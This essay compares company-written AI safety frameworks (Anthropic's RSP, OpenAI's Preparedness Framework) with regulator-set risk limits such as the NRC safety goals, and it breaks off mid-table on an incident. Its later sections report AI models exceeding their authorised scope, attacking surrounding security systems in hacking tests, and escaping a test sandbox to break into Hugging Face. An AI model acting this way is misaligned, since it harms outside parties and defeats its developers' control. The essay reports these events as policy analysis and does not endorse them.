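# Who Decides How Much Catastrophic AI Risk Is Acceptable: Company-Written and Chinese Party-State-Written Safety Rules

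## What acceptable risk means and what makes a decision about it legitimate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer expert questions on many subjects. Catastrophic risk is the chance that such a model leads to very large harm. The usual examples are mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped someone build, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system that escapes human control. Developers have not agreed on a numerical threshold for "catastrophic". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, cites as one reference point the British government's National Risk Register, in which a catastrophic event is one that kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

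Someone has to decide how much of this risk is tolerable in return for what the models offer. American developers largely decide this themselves, in published safety frameworks that describe how they will test their models for severe dangers and respond to what they find. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. In China, bodies under the Communist Party and the government write national frameworks and standards. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe had no part in writing either kind of document.

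Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They found that in these older industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and firms have to prove that they meet it. Whether or not this arrangement suits AI, it raises the question of who has standing, meaning a recognised claim to take part in a decision or to make it on behalf of others.

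### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Even a skilful estimate of both leaves open whether the risk is too high, which has to be decided separately.

Suppose analysts estimate that releasing a certain model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. Even if nobody disputes the estimate, it doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Many ordinary products kill more than 100 people a year, and the model might save more lives than that through medical research. On the other hand, the deaths would come all at once. On average, nobody would die in 999 years out of 1,000, and 100,000 people would die in the other year.

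The invented model meets one kind of risk limit used in other industries but fails another. Spread over roughly 8 billion people, 100 expected deaths a year come to about one chance in 80 million for each person. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators cap the risk to any one individual at one in a million a year, so the model is well within that limit. Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 0.00001 divided by N². For 100,000 deaths, N is 10,000 and the limit is one in ten trillion, so the model's risk is ten billion times too high. The results differ because the individual limit protects each person from bearing too much risk, whereas the Dutch rule treats one huge loss as far worse than the same number of scattered deaths, and the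 risk estimate can't be used to decide which approach is right.

Regulators who share the second attitude still disagree about the number. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the British rule for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of one in a million, while the Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues found three ways to set such figures: looking at the risks people already run in daily life, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied another industry, which is a weak guide for frontier AI because its benefits may be unlike those of any existing industry.

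Consent is one of the tests that risk managers use for whether a risk is acceptable. A mountaineer who takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of death has consented to it, but the 8 billion people in the example have not consented to the risk they bear while the developer collects the revenue. Koessler and colleagues argue from this mismatch that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit, and that companies should do so only where regulators have not. The argument is a good one, but it also applies to national regulators, which answer to only some of the people at risk and give deaths abroad much the same weight as a developer gives deaths outside the company.

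Estimating a risk can't be fully separated from judging whether it is acceptable, because choosing the baseline for the estimate is already part of the judgement. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, a new model adds almost nothing. An analyst who counts only that addition (the marginal risk) can report a figure near zero while the world still faces 100 expected deaths a year. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that marginal baselines may let accepted risk rise step by step, which it calls "risk creep", but objects that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against careless competitors. Koessler and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline and behaves recklessly because it assumes they will.

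### Two kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, expressed as a likelihood and a severity of harm. A hypothetical threshold might require that a model's release not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than one in a million. A capability threshold is a predefined model ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, at which the developer must add safety measures. Regulators also use the amount of computation used to train a model as a crude first filter. The EU's AI Act sets its line at 10²⁵ operations.

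Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. How many people die also depends on how many attackers there are, what other resources they have, and how well society has prepared. Companies nonetheless rely on capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities far more easily than they can estimate deaths. Past incidents provide little data on frontier AI, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what the models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists' intentions and resources.

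Koessler and colleagues recommend that whoever writes the rules first set a risk threshold, then map the steps by which a model's ability could lead to harm, and then work backwards to the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. They want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. Until risk estimates become more reliable, the risk threshold should inform those decisions and the choice of capability thresholds, but not dictate either. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has a finished model and a launch date, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, a problem they think could be partly remedied by outside assessors and by regulators who check the figures or make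 their own.

In 2024 they found no frontier company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Companies have since put more detail into a second stage, in which they decide whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold is safe enough to release with safeguards in place. According to tests quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon assesses whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither phrase contains a number, so each company decides how much remaining risk is acceptable when it interprets "sufficiently" or "appropriately". Setting a capability threshold also involves a judgement about acceptable risk. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an ability that could enable a threat, and a developer that waits for that level before adding safeguards accepts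 whatever danger exists below it.

The Forum lists the trade-off between risk and benefit as unfinished work that "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input", and does not claim that developers can settle it among themselves.

### Two senses of legitimacy, and three sources of it

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), treated an authority as legitimate when people regard its commands as binding, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in lawfully made rules. Polls can measure legitimacy in this sense. Philosophers more often ask whether people have good reason to accept a decision, whatever they believe about it. The public may therefore like a company that has no justified claim to set the odds of other people's deaths, or distrust a regulator that is lawful and careful.

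Political scientists have divided the second sense by where the justification comes from. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union, Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from authorisation by the people a decision binds, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results for them. Vivien Schmidt's 2013 article, also about the EU, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between the two, including open records, fair procedure, accountable officials and a hearing for those with an interest. On Schmidt's account, strong results can partly make up for weak authorisation, and the reverse. A fair process cannot make up for missing authorisation or bad results, but a secretive or corrupt one can discredit both. A company that consults widely and publishes everything would therefore improve its throughput legitimacy without gaining a mandate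 from anyone.

Output legitimacy is a poor support where the harm is rare and enormous. In the invented case, with a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the chance that ten years pass without the attack is 0.999^10, or about 99%. If the true yearly risk were one in a million, ten years without an attack would be almost certain. A decade without disaster therefore hardly distinguishes the two cases, although one model is a thousand times more dangerous than the other. A clean record is little evidence that a developer or a ministry chose the right limit, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late for its victims.

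Defenders of expert authorship reply that the public knows little about these systems, that legislatures move slowly, and that a well-informed author will choose better limits than an ill-informed crowd. This argument is strong for estimating the risk, since virologists know things about pathogens that voters do not, but much weaker for judging whether the risk is acceptable. Building models does not teach engineers whether faster medical research justifies 100 expected deaths a year. Some expertise does help with that judgement, because people who misread the numbers cannot weigh them, but that is a reason to inform the people at risk before asking them whether they accept it.

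One answer to who should decide is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave an influential statement of it in *After the Revolution?* (1970), and it fits the common feeling that nobody should risk a stranger's life without asking. Its main difficulty is that it is circular. Who is affected depends on whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards, so one would have to know the decision before knowing who is entitled to a say in it. Robert Goodin concluded in a 2007 article on enfranchising affected interests that the consistent way to fix this is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and that this comes close to giving the whole world a say in everything.

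Giving everyone in the world a say sounds absurd for most decisions, but frontier AI could affect nearly everyone, because companies serve users worldwide and, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the harm could occur anywhere. No institution can collect the votes of 8 billion people, though, and the principle that everyone affected should have a say arguably covers the unborn too. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This helps when some people are affected only slightly, but does little when everyone's life is at stake. Other theorists give a say only to people whom a rule legally binds. That produces a workable electorate, a country's citizens, but excludes foreigners who would die in the same pandemic. A say can also be less than a vote, such as a representative, a chance to object before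 the rule is final, or a body that can challenge the rule on one's behalf. Whoever writes the risk limits could provide any of these without a world election.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The United States has once put a public number on a catastrophic risk from a privately run technology. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and left it to work out what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials then licensed reactors for years without stating how much remaining risk they were accepting. Until 1975 they had no method for calculating it.

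The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 forced the NRC to confront the issue. In October 1980 its standing committee of expert advisers proposed a trial set of numerical limits. The history distinguishes the technical work of quantifying risk from the "predominantly social and political task" of setting the limits. Industry also made proposals. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that a utility's wish to protect its investment may lead it to demand more safety than the public would. He conceded that this self-interest would not extend to measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites, so the regulator would have to require them. Much the same limit applies to frontier developers' argument that a catastrophe would ruin them too.

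The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities, published a draft for comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. That policy has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
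- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If 5 people in 10,000 die in ordinary accidents each year, the first objective allows one more death a year per 2 million people. The Commission reasoned that people living near a plant would then have no special cause for concern.

Public comment did not make every part of the policy stricter. The 1983 revision dropped a pledge to keep risks to society as low as reasonably achievable, and the final text left out a numerical limit on core melts. Some respondents rejected the whole exercise, and NRC (2024) lists in its document archive a comment that opposed "any attempt by NRC to promote policy defining acceptable risks". The goals do not replace regulations and cannot be the sole basis for a licence. The 1983 version excluded sabotage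 and the diversion of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. The Commission therefore set no number for deliberate misuse, which is a large part of what people fear from AI.

A settled number can also change in meaning when the estimate behind it changes. President Trump's May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to propose a "wholesale revision" of its rules and to reconsider its assumption that radiation harms people in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), a submission from an advocacy group, disputes the order's claim that the assumption lacks a sound scientific basis. If the NRC dropped the assumption, estimated cancer deaths from small doses would fall, and the same 0.1% would permit larger releases without anyone reconsidering the goal itself.

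### Four questions for any author of a risk limit

The nuclear case can be put as answers to four questions, and the same questions apply to a company or a party-state body.

1. Who authorised the author? Congress gave the nuclear regulator its task by statute, and voters can replace Congress. This is the input side of legitimacy.
2. Who could take part? Industry, public interest groups and academics attended the workshops, and anyone could comment on the 1982 draft. What matters here is who was in the room, when, and whether the author could still change its mind.
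3. Who can check or overrule the author? The NRC's advisers criticised its drafts in writing, Congress can rewrite the law, and a president has now ordered a revision, which shows that the power to overrule can loosen a limit as well as tighten it.
4. What recourse do the people harmed have? During the two-year trial nobody could litigate the goals in the Commission's own hearings. Victims of an accident can claim compensation under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which pools the industry's money for the purpose and also caps what the industry owes.

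## Anthropic writes and rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and keeps the old versions and a changelog online, so outsiders can see how the catastrophic risk it would accept has changed.

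### The pledge to pause

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge that is too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it passed half of the tests of its ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

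Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government policy, Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the document.

In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected a marginal baseline. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not count rivals' language models in the baseline, so a catastrophic risk from their models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. Anthropic could still loosen its limits in an emergency after consulting governments, for example if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

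Outside technical advisers helped with the text. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, and took security advice from researchers writing a report for the think tank RAND. It also invited comments from other groups working on risk assessment. The board then approved the policy. The procedure for changing it includes no public draft or comment period, and Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified two passages after readers pointed out ambiguities in the version already in force.

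The early revisions kept the pledge but changed what it required. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's update log (2026), the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the new version, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models one level below.

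In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be right, but the company was relaxing a standard it was about to have to meet, and nobody outside it could block the change.

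### The new condition about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole text with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safeguards are among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

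Whether Anthropic must delay a model now depends on its competitors. An appendix covers three situations, and Anthropic judges which of them applies:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
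- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and the company has not promised to delay in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which commits it only to considering a pause.

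Anthropic has also removed the 2023 casualty and damage figures. It now describes catastrophic risk through examples ("existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems") and declines to adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic would now decide whether an accident that killed 5,000 people counts, whereas the old wording clearly included it.

Much also depends on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has rewritten twice. In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Since July a model has counted as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

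In Anthropic's example of doubling, growth in computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it by as much, the overall pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not count the second test as met. It defends this reading by arguing that the threshold should identify runaway acceleration. The same definition determines when the delay promises apply and when Anthropic must submit a risk report to outside review.

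### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an announcement published the same day, saying that its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that the American government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that a single company cannot provide some of the safeguards that higher levels would need. It cites RAND's judgement that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

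Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

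The argument is coherent, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and if all of them do, none of them will stop. Anthropic guarded against that reasoning in its 2023 footnote. The argument also depends on an estimate that Anthropic's presence at the frontier prevents more harm than its models add, and Anthropic gains from a favourable estimate. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

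To its credit, Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly when it could have kept it and defined the higher levels so loosely that it always passed. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Withdrawing a promise openly is easier to criticise than quietly weakening it. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the company closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders regard the rewrite as a broken commitment.

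### Who inside the company can refuse

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make most of the decisions. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, to hold the company to its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The table shows how the July 2026 policy divides powers among the three.

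| Decision | Who makes it | What the Trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves | Give its opinion |
| Approve a risk report and the release plans that follow | Chief executive and officer | Read the report afterwards |
| Go ahead when the case rests largely on rivals' models posing the risk anyway | Chief executive and officer, with the board's approval | Refuse approval |
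| Choose outside reviewers for a risk report | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Refuse approval, or request a review |

The Trust gained its powers over outside review in April 2026. Unless the Trust requests one, a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust's power to refuse approval when Anthropic cites its rivals as a justification is the strongest check in the policy, because the 2026 rewrite rests on that argument.

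Outside the policy, the Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, through a special share it holds. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, an account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, notes that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to replace directors and rely on them to act.

When the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the public has no part in choosing trustees. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the trustees elect their own successors and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

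The same post lists seven board seats. The Trust fills four, but one of those was vacant in early October. The board could therefore split three against three, in which case the chief executive has the deciding vote. The structure proposed for the public listing also gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but doesn't see it as an AI safety body.

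### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used its discretion cautiously. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model with partners it chose so that they could find and fix such flaws first.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this choice. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developers, one concerns automated research, and none covers cyberattacks. Anthropic relied instead on its general freedom to hold models back, which it had made explicit in the policy at the start of that month.

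Critics objected that one company had decided alone who would get the model and who would have to wait. This objection is weaker than an objection to a release if the concern is imposed risk, because fewer attackers can get a withheld model. Withholding a model still leaves some risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted merely possessing a dangerous model as a hazard because someone might steal it.

The critics have a stronger case about the list of partners. By choosing who could search for flaws first, Anthropic also chose whose systems would be protected first, and a hospital or foreign power company left off the list had no way to contest its exclusion. Anthropic had good reasons to act quickly and keep the list short, but a public agency responsible for critical infrastructure would have had a better claim to draw it up.

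### How the frameworks compare

Anthropic's framework scored highest in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI of 12 companies' published frameworks. The study used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the passages behind it and a suggested improvement, so that others could check their judgements.

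Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score among the 12 on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with known methods.

The researchers scored whether a commitment appears on paper, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and suggest that low scores may be natural for a field much younger than aviation. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite.

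Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the study's term for a risk threshold. The companies wrote of "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without giving any condition that an outsider could measure, which makes it hard to notice when a company starts accepting more risk. If the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had capped the yearly probability of a catastrophe, anyone could have checked whether the 2026 version raised the cap.

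The gap between the median score (20%) and the combined best practice (75%) was widest in governance. At least half of the companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many companies qualified steps as serious as pausing development with phrases such as "as appropriate", and left unclear who had the final say. Several already measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues also thought could lead to risk creep. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

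### The case against company authorship, and the replies

The objection to letting developers write these rules applies even to the best-scoring one. The developer profits from taking the risk, and the people exposed to it have no vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each of Anthropic's seven founders, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. The developer can also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 under a procedure it had written itself.

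Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about profit. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund for public purposes. The board may add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value. After two such rises, to 2.25 times the baseline value, the fund could hold 9%. Sharing the gains is better than keeping them all, but people can benefit from a risk without having agreed to it. Because the fund grows with the company, it also gives its beneficiaries no particular stake in stricter limits.

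Defenders of company authorship first argue that Anthropic's staff know what their models can do, and that a legislature would struggle to write a useful test for bioweapons knowledge. Like the general case for expert authorship, this argument concerns only competence, and Anthropic's competence has limits too, since it admits that it can't determine from its tests whether a model has crossed a biological threshold.

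Competence also includes speed, because models change in months and a slow rule may be useless by the time it arrives. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, while the American nuclear regulator took nearly six years to settle its safety goals. But moving quickly can leave critics less time to object. The nuclear regulator's critics had years to object to its draft, whereas Anthropic could drop its policy's central promise without giving the public any notice.

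Publication does more for legitimacy because it lets others check the author. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, discloses where it has cut the public version, and shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches anonymously. Few critics could have documented the changes to its policy without the changelog. But publishing a decision doesn't give readers a part in making it.

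The offer of September 2026 goes further than publication. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators improve oversight because they can see things that a company would leave out of a report. However, their access depends on the company's consent, and access alone does not let them stop a release. Mowshowitz takes the stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

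The only reply that directly addresses authorisation is that there was no law to defer to. A company does not normally need a mandate to sell a legal product. If no regulator has set a limit on catastrophic risk, the developer must set one or do without, and a voluntary limit is better than none. Koessler and colleagues accept company-written limits on these terms, as a substitute for a regulator's.

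A company that sets its own risk limit because government has not acted should do so only temporarily and be ready to hand over the decision. Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes that outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and it has drafted a federal bill. It is harder to say whether a company may loosen its limit in the meantime. Anthropic did so and gave the lack of government action as one reason, although that lack was also its best justification for setting a limit itself.

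## OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy has one, and on 1 September 2026 the company announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed it. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Everyone with the power to approve or stop the release worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

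### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI sets out its rules in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document it first published in December 2023. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High capability threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it brings a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

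In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can mount, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

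The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since someone might steal it or it might act on its own. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and compile the results in a report.
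2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks".
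5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but doesn't have to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 text, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. For that reason, the post says the document "isn't much of a commitment".

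The 2025 version also says that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, though several commended OpenAI for publishing it.

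Requiring OpenAI to announce a change is better than letting it change silently, but the other conditions are weaker than they look. The test of overall risk uses a marginal baseline, so it allows risk creep. OpenAI could also easily stay more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. When OpenAI explained the Astra release, it argued that its safeguards were sufficient and did not invoke this clause.

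### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent that takes actions with software tools, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

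OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff were now expected to pause any activity that triggered an urgent alert unless they established within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

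OpenAI also said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, it had expected to do this before any model reached Critical. It had set the Critical threshold in advance but had listed detailed safeguards only for High models. It worked out the safeguards for a Critical model after finding that it might already have one. Koessler and colleagues wanted to avoid this situation by setting limits early.

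OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, having continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls during the pause. Four days later it formally declared Astra Critical. Because the declaration came only after the new controls were in place, the rule to halt development arguably never took effect.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents strong evidence for the finding. OpenAI tested the model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra discovered and used two more that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

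In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on automated filters and account monitoring to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. The company also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems during the hardest hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not estimate the remaining chance of severe harm, so readers can't compare it with any limit.

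OpenAI promised fuller results in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model at launch. According to the news agency AFP, the rollout began on 3 September with selected customers. OpenAI had said it would first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and later extend it to other defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake. Two days before the release began, outsiders heard that OpenAI considered Astra safe enough, and they were to see the fuller evidence only at launch.

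On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, so the company's own tests can apparently still stop a release. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its scope.

### What Hugging Face learned, and when

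Before OpenAI assessed Astra, its other models had already harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had not accepted that risk. This happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI ran the models without the filters it uses in its products to measure their full capabilities. The Preparedness Framework calls for such tests because a model that refuses dangerous requests may seem less capable than it is. These tests therefore created risks for companies outside OpenAI as well.

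The models were not supposed to have open internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment, used it to get online, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates on which each company acted.

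| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | Agents attack its systems | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Discloses the break-in | |
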